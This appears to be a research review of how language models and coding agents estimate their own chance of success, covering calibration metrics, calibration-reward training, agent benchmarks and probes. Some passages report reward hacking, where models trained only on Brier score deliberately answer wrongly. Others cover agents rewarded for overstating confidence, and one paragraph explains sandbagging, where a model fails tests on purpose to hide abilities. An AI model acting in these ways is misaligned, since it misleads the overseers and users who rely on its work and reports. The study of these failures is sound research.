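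Reasoning can worsen calibration even without further training. In the same experiments, pretrained models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer immediately, but miscalibrated when they reasoned first.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes a problem with using the probability of the answer's tokens as the forecast. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer before it reaches the final line. If it has already written "so the total is 42", it will assign 42 a probability close to 1 in the final line, even if the earlier steps were doubtful.

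These inflated probabilities can still be informative. In an experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72. Recalibration on similar questions could remove much of the calibration error without changing the ranking of the answers. On six other sets of questions, the AUROC was only 0.60, so the probabilities would be less informative even after recalibration.

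Reinforcement learning for reasoning adds a further problem. In its standard form, the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound answer, and the reward does not depend on any confidence the model states.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way. Its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked for its confidence, nearly all of its forecasts were between 90% and 100%.

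The model's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but this may not reflect better forecasts, because the model also got 37% of the questions wrong. A forecaster that always predicts 100% has an ECE equal to its failure rate, so its ECE falls whenever accuracy rises, even if its forecasts stay the same. The model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. On the six other sets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

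The same kind of forecaster can look excellent on easy questions. On CommonsenseQA, one of the six sets, every method that Damani and colleagues tested was roughly 90% accurate. The model's uniformly high confidence happened to match that success rate, so it seemed well calibrated even though its forecasts did not distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

Newer models can still be poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a later model, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 on HotpotQA before they trained it further. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers had an ECE of 0.42 before recalibration. These figures don't show which model is better calibrated, because the tasks and methods differ, but both errors are too large to safely apply a threshold to the models' raw confidence percentages.

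### Whether forecasting conflicts with doing the task

Unlike an external predictor, a system that forecasts its own success can also change the outcome. Zhou and colleagues base their premise about conflicting aims on this difference.

In the extreme case, a system rewarded only for its Brier score does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If it makes an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success and states 60% confidence, its expected score is 0.24, whereas an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0, the best possible.

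A model rewarded only for the accuracy of its forecasts can learn to give wrong answers and predict that they are wrong. Damani and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had reached 63% accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score as its only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its calibration was perfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell below 0.1% on four sets of questions.

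Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding both the answer and the forecast. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the model 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, and then subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

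The expected score rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model always does best on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero.

If the forecast penalty has weight k, a model with probability p of answering correctly has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately failing any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. This conflict in incentives disappears only if k is at most 1.

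Tan and colleagues tested this prediction on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed. When they rewarded only correctness, the model answered 63% of the easy questions correctly, 43% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. Accuracy was almost the same with k = 1, but with k = 2 it fell to 53%, 23% and 10%. The relative loss was largest on the hard questions, as the formula implies. Doubling the penalty made almost no difference on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A faulty reward may therefore seem harmless on one set of problems and still do serious damage on a different one.

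Chow's rule helps explain why the combined reward works. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). The best policy is to answer when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. If t is two thirds, a wrong answer loses 2 points, which matches the developer whose loss is twice the gain.

The RLCR reward equals the average result over quizzes whose thresholds t are distributed between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − t). Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below c and abstaining from the rest. The model's expected reward is highest when it states p, its actual probability of being correct.

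Training on a single threshold teaches a model much less. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 50%. When they later asked the model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. Its training had required it to judge only whether its chance of being right was above 50%, not whether it was 60% or 90%.

The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward. In every row, the forecast comes after the answer. The separate classifier is an external predictor. It is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers to judge the first model's solutions.

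| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

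Calibration training lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other datasets. It also improved the AUROC, which means the model learned to better separate its likely successes from its likely failures. Recalibrating the confidence scores with a single increasing function can't do this, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

Because the classifier is also given the finished answer, this comparison avoids the timing problem of the 2022 study. The self-estimates were slightly better on HotpotQA and clearly better at ranking answers on unfamiliar questions. But when the training questions were maths problems, the classifier was better at ranking answers to similar problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A version of RLCR that began with training on written analyses of uncertainty matched the classifier's 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects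 was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

Much of that fall occurred because the model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer, a habit from its maths training. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Skipping it reduced the average output from 249 tokens to 113, close to the ordinary model's 92. Getting the best self-estimates therefore requires longer answers, even if accuracy stays the same.

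Later papers disagree about whether the conflict between accuracy and calibration is gone. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the weight on the Brier reward traded accuracy against calibration and did not consistently improve both. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that the two goals can push a model's parameters in conflicting directions during training. *RL-ARC* (2026), which builds on the combined reward, aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", a more modest goal than avoiding any loss.

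These findings don't contradict the proof, which concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, not whether training will find it. When Tan and colleagues used a reward that gave no incentive to fail on purpose, accuracy on the easier problems in a maths set was only 33%, compared with 53% when they rewarded only correctness.

The combined reward may also weaken the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected reward for correctness, but only 0.03 to p². This could slow learning on difficult problems, even though every improvement still increases the reward.

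One remedy is to apply each reward to a different part of the output. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses the correctness reward to train the model's reasoning and the calibration reward to train its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a simpler version, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and stated confidence of a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model kept an accuracy of 62.0% and reached an ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53 because it had mostly learned to state its average success rate for every question.

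The premise also includes a concern about feedback between the system and its user, which these experiments don't address. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on whether developers accept its fixes. If developers accept more fixes from an agent that claims 95% confidence than from one that claims 60%, the training rewards the agent for overstating its confidence.

RLCR avoids the loop during training because its reward depends on comparing answers with known solutions, not on users' reactions. A system that later learns from its users loses this protection. An external predictor trained to predict whether users accept the work would also forecast acceptance instead of success, but it couldn't change the agent's work to make its forecasts come true.

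The conflict is a real danger when the reward is badly designed, but good design makes it small or avoidable. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with one short correct answer, so it is weaker support for relying on the confidence of a large commercial agent whose training is secret.

### When to trust a self-estimate

The best reason to trust a system's confidence is a record of good forecasts on the same kind of task. Calibration on other tasks is a poor substitute. Even the RLCR model's expected calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. The recorded forecasts must also come from the same stage as the decision, because a system that forecasts well after finishing its answer may not do so from the question alone.

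The system's confidence must also tend to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. A team can check this by computing the AUROC or by comparing success rates between tasks with high and low forecasts.

A team without graded outcomes can still check whether a model's forecasts are consistent. Damani and colleagues asked a model the same question several times, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be no more than 1. A model that gives 80% to "1912" in one attempt and 70% to "1915" in another has a total of 1.5, so at least one of the forecasts is too high. A total near 1 doesn't prove that the forecasts are right, though. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions.

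A system's well-calibrated estimate of its own success is enough when nobody has relevant information that the system lacks, or when that information wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a developer hands a bug to an agent only if the chance of a fix is at least two thirds. If the agent puts its chances at 95% and the team's records could lower that only to 85%, the developer should hand over the bug either way.

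The number of outcomes the team needs depends on how close the success rate is to the threshold. Suppose the team wants the observed rate for green tasks to differ from the two-thirds threshold by at least two standard errors, a common allowance for chance. If half of the green tasks succeed, about 36 outcomes are enough to show that the rate is below the threshold. To show that the rate is above it, the team needs about 108 outcomes if 75% succeed and about 756 if 70% succeed.

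## Self-estimates on coding and multi-step tasks

Most of the experiments on rewarding calibration used questions with one short answer, but a coding agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether its fix works.

### Why a long run is harder to forecast

A small error in an agent's estimate of its skill at each step grows into a larger error in its forecast for a long task. Suppose a bug fix takes 50 steps and one bad step ruins it. If each step has an independent 98% chance of going right, the fix has a 36% chance of working (0.98⁵⁰). An agent that puts the chance at 99% per step would forecast 61%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but then they also have to estimate how often they will.

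Before it starts, the agent also doesn't know which files it will need, what errors it will meet or how the final tests will check its work.

Even with all of this information, the result can vary from run to run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, from which they used 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task with success rate p as

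(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

A forecaster who knew only a task's exact success probability, p, would have an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is a quarter of the gap between the consistency score and 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The best possible Brier score for forecasts made before the run would therefore be about 0.11 at the lowest consistency and 0.03 at the highest, or 0.14 and 0.04 after correcting for the small number of runs.

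The agents forecast their own success after the run, when they could review the whole attempt, yet their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.57. Random variation therefore explains only part of their error.

### Forecasts before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, then wrote the code in a separate session. The prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction of success would lead to "a very costly mistake", but every model still overestimated its success rate.

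Most models ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones and no better at ranking tasks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and ranking seemed to improve, but most still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

In the next experiment, each model played a contractor and was offered nine BigCodeBench tasks, one after another. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining earned nothing. To maximize its expected earnings, a model should therefore accept a task only when it estimates its chance of success at more than one half.

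Suppose a model is offered a task that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. Its chance of solving the task is 40%, but it estimates 70%. It accepts because that estimate implies an average gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40, but its actual average result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −$0.20. If the real chance were 60% and the estimate 90%, the estimate would still be 30 percentage points too high, but accepting would be the right decision because the model would gain $0.20 on average.

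Half of the contracts came from tasks that every tested model had solved, and half from tasks that none had solved. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn zero on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. After each accepted contract, the model was told whether its code had passed. The prompt also included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

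No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with experience. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at ranking tasks. If a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfil and a share b of those it can't, its average profit per contract is (a − b) / 2 dollars. Accepting every contract earns zero, while accepting 65% of those it can fulfil and 35% of those it can't earns an average of 15 cents. A model that already ranks tasks better than chance can therefore earn more just by becoming more selective.

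Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a forecast cutoff above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all decisions.

The cutoffs also show how much a model dislikes risk. Let u(w) be the value a model places on a total profit of w. At its cutoff p, it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

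p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) is 0, u(1) is 1 and the cutoff at zero profit is 0.7, then u(−1) is −0.7 / 0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All of the models were risk-averse to some degree, which partly offset their overconfidence. If forecasts are 20 points too high, a 70% cutoff on the forecast works like a 50% cutoff on the real chance.

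The models' decisions were thus approximately rational, and they lost money because their forecasts were inflated. But each model had to write its probability and then its decision on the same line, so it may have chosen a decision to fit the number it had just written. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the same confidence guides a model's decisions when nobody asks for a number.

Overconfidence could also expose sandbagging, in which a model aims for a low test score to hide its abilities. Suppose a model aims for 50 right answers out of 100 and predicts that it will solve every question it attempts. It attempts 50 questions and deliberately fails the rest. If it solves only 60% of those it attempts, it scores 30 instead of 50.

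### Forecasts during the run

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts of its own success to improve as it learned more about its task. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix an issue in an existing code repository. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each task. The agent estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its fix.

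Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first call. Models that reason before replying did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

Early in the run, the Sonnet models got better at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail, but they later became worse at this than when they started. Their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which separated these from the rest. It then rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, which closed the gap. Several of the models ranked tasks much better again when they reflected on the finished fix.

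Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence instead fell as attempts progressed when separate sessions of the agent's own model reviewed the unfinished work. The average forecast chance of success dropped from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The prompts may explain the difference. Barkan's agents rated work they were still doing, while Kaddour's reviewers looked at someone's unfinished work and were told to consider signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is unclear from these two studies.

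In Kaddour's study, confidence fell at nearly the same rate in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% of the tasks. Its reviewers' average forecast fell from 37% at the halfway point to 17% at the three-quarter point, so it must have been close to the actual rate somewhere in between. The AUROC was 0.52 at both points, which means the forecasts barely distinguished the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. A team that checked only the average, at the right moment, would have missed this and thought the forecasts were good. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

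### Forecasts after the run

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that requires changing an average of 107 lines across four files per task. The table compares three kinds of reviewer for each model. One made a forecast before the run, one judged the finished fix, and one was told to look for bugs in the finished fix before making a forecast.

The last two columns are calculated from the published results. "Bias removed" is the Brier score after subtracting the reviewer's average error from every forecast. "Constant" is the Brier score from forecasting the model's actual success rate for every task, as forecaster A did.

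| Model (success rate) | Reviewer | Mean forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier, bias removed | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the run | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | After the run | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the run | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
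| | After the run | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the run | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | After the run | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Every reviewer was overconfident on average, and every reviewer's raw probabilities had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the average success rate.

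For all three models, forecasts made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary forecasts made after it, even though the later reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix can distract a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the browser qutebrowser. The reviewer who forecast before the run gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer who saw the finished fix found the code sensible and gave it an 82% chance, but the fix failed.

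That is a single chosen case, and the overall pattern could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the experiment can't show that forecasting earlier is better, or even that most of these reviewers ranked tasks better than chance.

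### Bias and weak discrimination

The instruction to look for bugs reduced ECE for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also increased the average length of a review from 12.7 steps to 23.4 and the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Such an instruction can help in two ways. It can lower the reviewer's forecasts for good and bad fixes alike, which improves calibration when forecasts are too high. It can also lower forecasts for bad fixes more than for good ones, which improves discrimination as well.

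For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts by 0.11 on fixes that worked and 0.12 on fixes that failed, so it did little except make the forecasts more pessimistic. The reductions were 0.08 and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.05 and 0.18 for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger reductions on failed fixes suggest that these two reviewers found real faults, but neither reviewer's difference was statistically significant.

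Recalibration can also lower the forecasts, without a longer review. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the formula on separate tasks, so 0.01 may understate the error. A team with no graded outcomes yet could still use the bug-finding prompt, although the forecasts would remain too high.

The Brier score equals the square of the average error, which measures bias, plus the variance of the errors. GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews overestimated the chance of success by 0.39 on average (0.38 if calculated from the rounded means). Subtracting 0.39 from every forecast would lower the Brier score by 0.39², or 0.15, from 0.40 to 0.25. That would still be worse than the constant forecast's 0.23, because the forecasts vary from task to task in ways that have little to do with success.

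In the earlier example, accepting a finished fix saved the developer 2.5 hours if it was good and wasted 2 hours if it was bad, compared with discarding it. Accepting all 100 of GPT-5.2-Codex's fixes would save 87.5 hours on the 35 good ones and waste 130 on the rest, a net loss of 42.5 hours. If recalibration puts every forecast near 35%, below the 44% threshold for accepting a fix, the developer discards everything and avoids that loss. But the developer also gives up the 87.5 hours from the good fixes, and gaining them would require forecasts that separate good fixes from bad ones.

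Combining forecasts can improve ranking but worsen calibration. For each GPT-5.2-Codex task, Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the forecasts made before and after the run. This gave the best AUROC for that model (0.68) but the worst ECE (0.44).

### Calibration in newer agents

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, with its full history available. They found that calibration had clearly improved. Earlier models were often badly overconfident, while the ratings from recent ones, particularly Claude models, were much closer to their actual success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

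Discrimination improved less. It generally got better on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat or, in some of the most recent models, fell. These agents' confidence roughly matched how often they succeeded overall but did not predict which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was still no better than random for choosing which results to keep, and the 26 tasks are too few for precise comparisons.

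Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents had ECEs from 0.07 to 0.64 and AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. According to averages published by Princeton, only 3 of the 15 agents had self-estimates with a lower Brier score than a constant forecast of the agent's own success rate. The three most accurate agents, which succeeded on 79% to 80% of tasks, all did worse than the constant forecast. One of them had a success rate of 80% and a Brier score of 0.19, while always forecasting 80% would have scored 0.16.

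Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmarks. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained mistakes such as wrong answer keys. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks. Faulty tests in a coding benchmark would also make agents look overconfident.

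Rabanser and colleagues defend testing only self-assessment by noting that companies that rent out the leading models don't expose the models' internal states, that using a second model as a judge adds cost, and that a trained predictor needs labelled data. They go too far in concluding that asking the agent is the only method available to people with ordinary access to these models. A team that checks the agent's work already collects labels and can use them for recalibration.

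The newest model in the comparison is Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The other studies discussed here use older models, so this evidence doesn't show how well models released since mid-2026 forecast their own success.

### Reading an agent's internal states

A probe can forecast an agent's success better than a simple measure of the agent's output probabilities. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested this on three small open models with 6.7, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The agents had up to ten turns to complete tasks in Bash (a command-line language), SQL (a database language) or Python.

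Mammen and colleagues' most successful probe averages the model's final-layer hidden states from the end of each action in a run. It compresses the average to 64 numbers and uses logistic regression to turn them into a probability of success. The researchers fitted each probe on four fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had a forecast for every task.

They compared it with two forecasters built from the probabilities of the agent's output tokens. One used only the average probability, and the other used 48 features of how the probabilities changed during the run. Both had also learned from past outcomes.

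| Model | Tasks | Success rate | AUROC, average token probability | AUROC, 48 features | AUROC, probe | Brier, probe | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | Bash | 33.5% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| | SQL | 71.3% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | Python | 51.0% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Bash | 30.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
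| | SQL | 67.4% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| | Python | 47.3% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | Bash | 22.5% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| | SQL | 50.0% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| | Python | 35.6% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The probe ranked runs better than both alternatives in eight of the nine comparisons, and its ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07. Unlike the raw percentages from Kaddour's reviewers, its forecasts had a lower Brier score than a constant forecast in every row, though barely for DeepSeek-Coder on Bash.

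These results don't show that a probe would beat a large agent's stated confidence. Mammen and colleagues didn't ask their agents for percentages, and their tasks were much shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro. They propose using the probe to catch a failing run before it does damage, but the version they tested averages over all the agent's actions, so it produces a forecast only at the end of the run.

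### No external predictor on the same tasks

None of these four studies trained an assessor or any other external predictor on outcome records and tested it on the same tasks. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.62 is hard to interpret. The model may be failing to use evidence that a better forecaster would use, or there may be little evidence to find. An external predictor that reached 0.80 on the same tasks would point to the first explanation, but one that also reached only 0.62 would not settle which is correct.

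The constant forecasts show that a simple outside rule can give more accurate probabilities than an overconfident agent, but they don't show that an outsider could rank the tasks better.

Kaddour and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they had GPT and Gemini models judge each other's fixes as well as their own. On GPT's fixes, both GPT and Gemini reviewers had an AUROC of 0.55. On Gemini's fixes, Gemini reviewers had 0.57 and GPT reviewers had 0.39. The outside judges were no better, but each figure comes from only 25 fixes, and none of the judges had learned from a record of past results.

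Agreement among several models did not help either. Before the run, the three models made the same pass-or-fail forecast on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. A record of whether other systems actually succeeded on the tasks could be much more informative than the models' opinions. Item response models already use such records to forecast coding agents' success, but none of these studies included an item response model.

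The contracts in Barkan's experiment can't fill this gap. Every model had solved the same half of the tasks and none had solved the other half, so any one model's results would have predicted the others' perfectly. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks this way to give each model an even chance of success, and the perfect agreement would not hold for ordinary tasks.

Human forecasts are also missing, because having programmers assess hundreds of long coding tasks would be expensive. Barkan and colleagues point to an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models usually judged their own performance about as accurately as people judged theirs, or better. That experiment didn't test how well a developer can forecast whether an agent will fix a bug.

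## Whether a system knows something about its success that outsiders cannot

When a language model processes a question, it computes hidden states that outsiders usually can't see. If the question is who directed an obscure film, those states may reflect whether the model has a name stored for it. An external predictor has to work from the wording of the question and the record of past results. The best argument for self-estimation is that the system has private information as well as the public information, so its forecasts should be better than an external predictor's.

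In the earlier example, an agent forecast 60% for every bug, and a team used its records to improve on that forecast. If the argument is right, the system would instead have the extra information, and the outsider could do no better than to forecast 60% for every bug.

### Defining and testing privileged knowledge

Privileged knowledge is information a system has about its own success that no outside observer can recover. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) treats a hidden state as a combination of a public part and a private part. The public part reflects features of the question that any model could compute by reading it, such as its topic. The private part reflects what happens inside one particular model, such as whether it retrieves a fact from memory.

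The phrase "no outside observer" needs qualifying, because anyone with the model's weights could run a copy and look at the answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) cite a criterion from Song and colleagues that a self-report must be more reliable than any process a third party could carry out with the same amount of computation or less. Under this criterion, the outsider may use another model of similar size to read the question, but may not run the system through a full attempt.

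Accurate self-forecasts don't prove that a system has privileged knowledge, because the question alone may contain everything needed to make them. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. For one set of labels, simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. For another set, random relabelling removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

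In the test for privileged knowledge, the system and an outsider read the same question, learn from the same past results, and forecast the system's success, so only the forecaster differs. The 2022 comparison between GPT-3 and an assessor didn't meet this condition, because only GPT-3's estimates reflected a finished answer.

Even in a fair comparison, the system might win simply because it is better at forecasting any model. Researchers can correct for this by having two models forecast both themselves and each other. Suppose that the AUROC of forecaster f on target t is

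a(f) + b(t) + s, with s included only when f and t are the same model

Here a(f) is the forecaster's general skill, b(t) is how predictable the target is, and s is the advantage of forecasting oneself. The sum of the two self-forecast AUROCs minus the sum of the two cross-forecast AUROCs is 2s, because the a and b terms cancel.

### Two models forecast themselves and each other

Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of swap with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models with the same number of layers. They trained each model to forecast its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. In one version the forecaster received only the question, and in the other it also received the target's answer. Each forecaster was tested on about 3,500 questions. The table gives the AUROCs.

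| Forecaster | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, answer in view | Llama's success, answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Given only the question, Qwen forecast its own success slightly better than Llama did, but it also forecast Llama's success slightly better than Llama itself did. The self-advantage s is (0.763 + 0.747 − 0.753 − 0.732) / 2, or about 0.01. With 3,500 test questions, chance could move that figure by about 0.02. For two pairs of smaller models, s is 0.005 and 0.009. The experiment therefore shows no clear self-advantage, though a small one remains possible.

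Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no forecasts that turn out right, is less informative here, though Xiao and colleagues put more weight on it. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right about 83.5% of the time. Given only the question, the trained forecasters correctly predicted whether Qwen would succeed 83.1% and 82.8% of the time.

When both models could see the answer, Qwen predicted the success of each clearly better than Llama did. Qwen's AUROC on Llama's answers rose from 0.753 to 0.875, while Llama's AUROC on its own answers rose only from 0.747 to 0.788.

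If a question asks for the capital of Australia and Llama answers "Sydney", a forecaster that has the right answer, Canberra, can put the chance of success near zero without any information about Llama. Once a forecaster sees Llama's answer, its task is to answer the question correctly itself. Qwen does this more often than Llama, which answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly.

When a model's answer is wrong, the model is also likely to repeat the mistake when judging it, which may be why Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than its own. The question-only version is therefore the better test of privileged knowledge, because it gives less advantage to the model that knows more.

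Because training might have obscured self-knowledge that the models already had, Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models forecast themselves and each other without any training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models forecast themselves and 0.694 when they forecast others. Qwen3-8B was the best forecaster of the five, but it forecast itself less well than it forecast any of the other four.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that forecasting correctness is a skill that carries over between models, the idea behind their single predictor for eight models.

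### How agreement can hide private information

Ashuach and colleagues object that a comparison on ordinary questions can miss privileged knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. An outside model can therefore use its own difficulty with a question to estimate how difficult the system will find it.

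For example, suppose a system and an outside model each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 500 right. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and exactly one is right on the other 200. The outside model can predict perfectly which questions it will get right itself, and it forecasts that the system will get the same ones right. The system has a private signal about its own success that is right 80% of the time on every kind of question.

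| Questions | Outsider's correct forecasts | System's correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 800 on which the models agree | 800 | 640 |
| 200 on which they disagree | 0 | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

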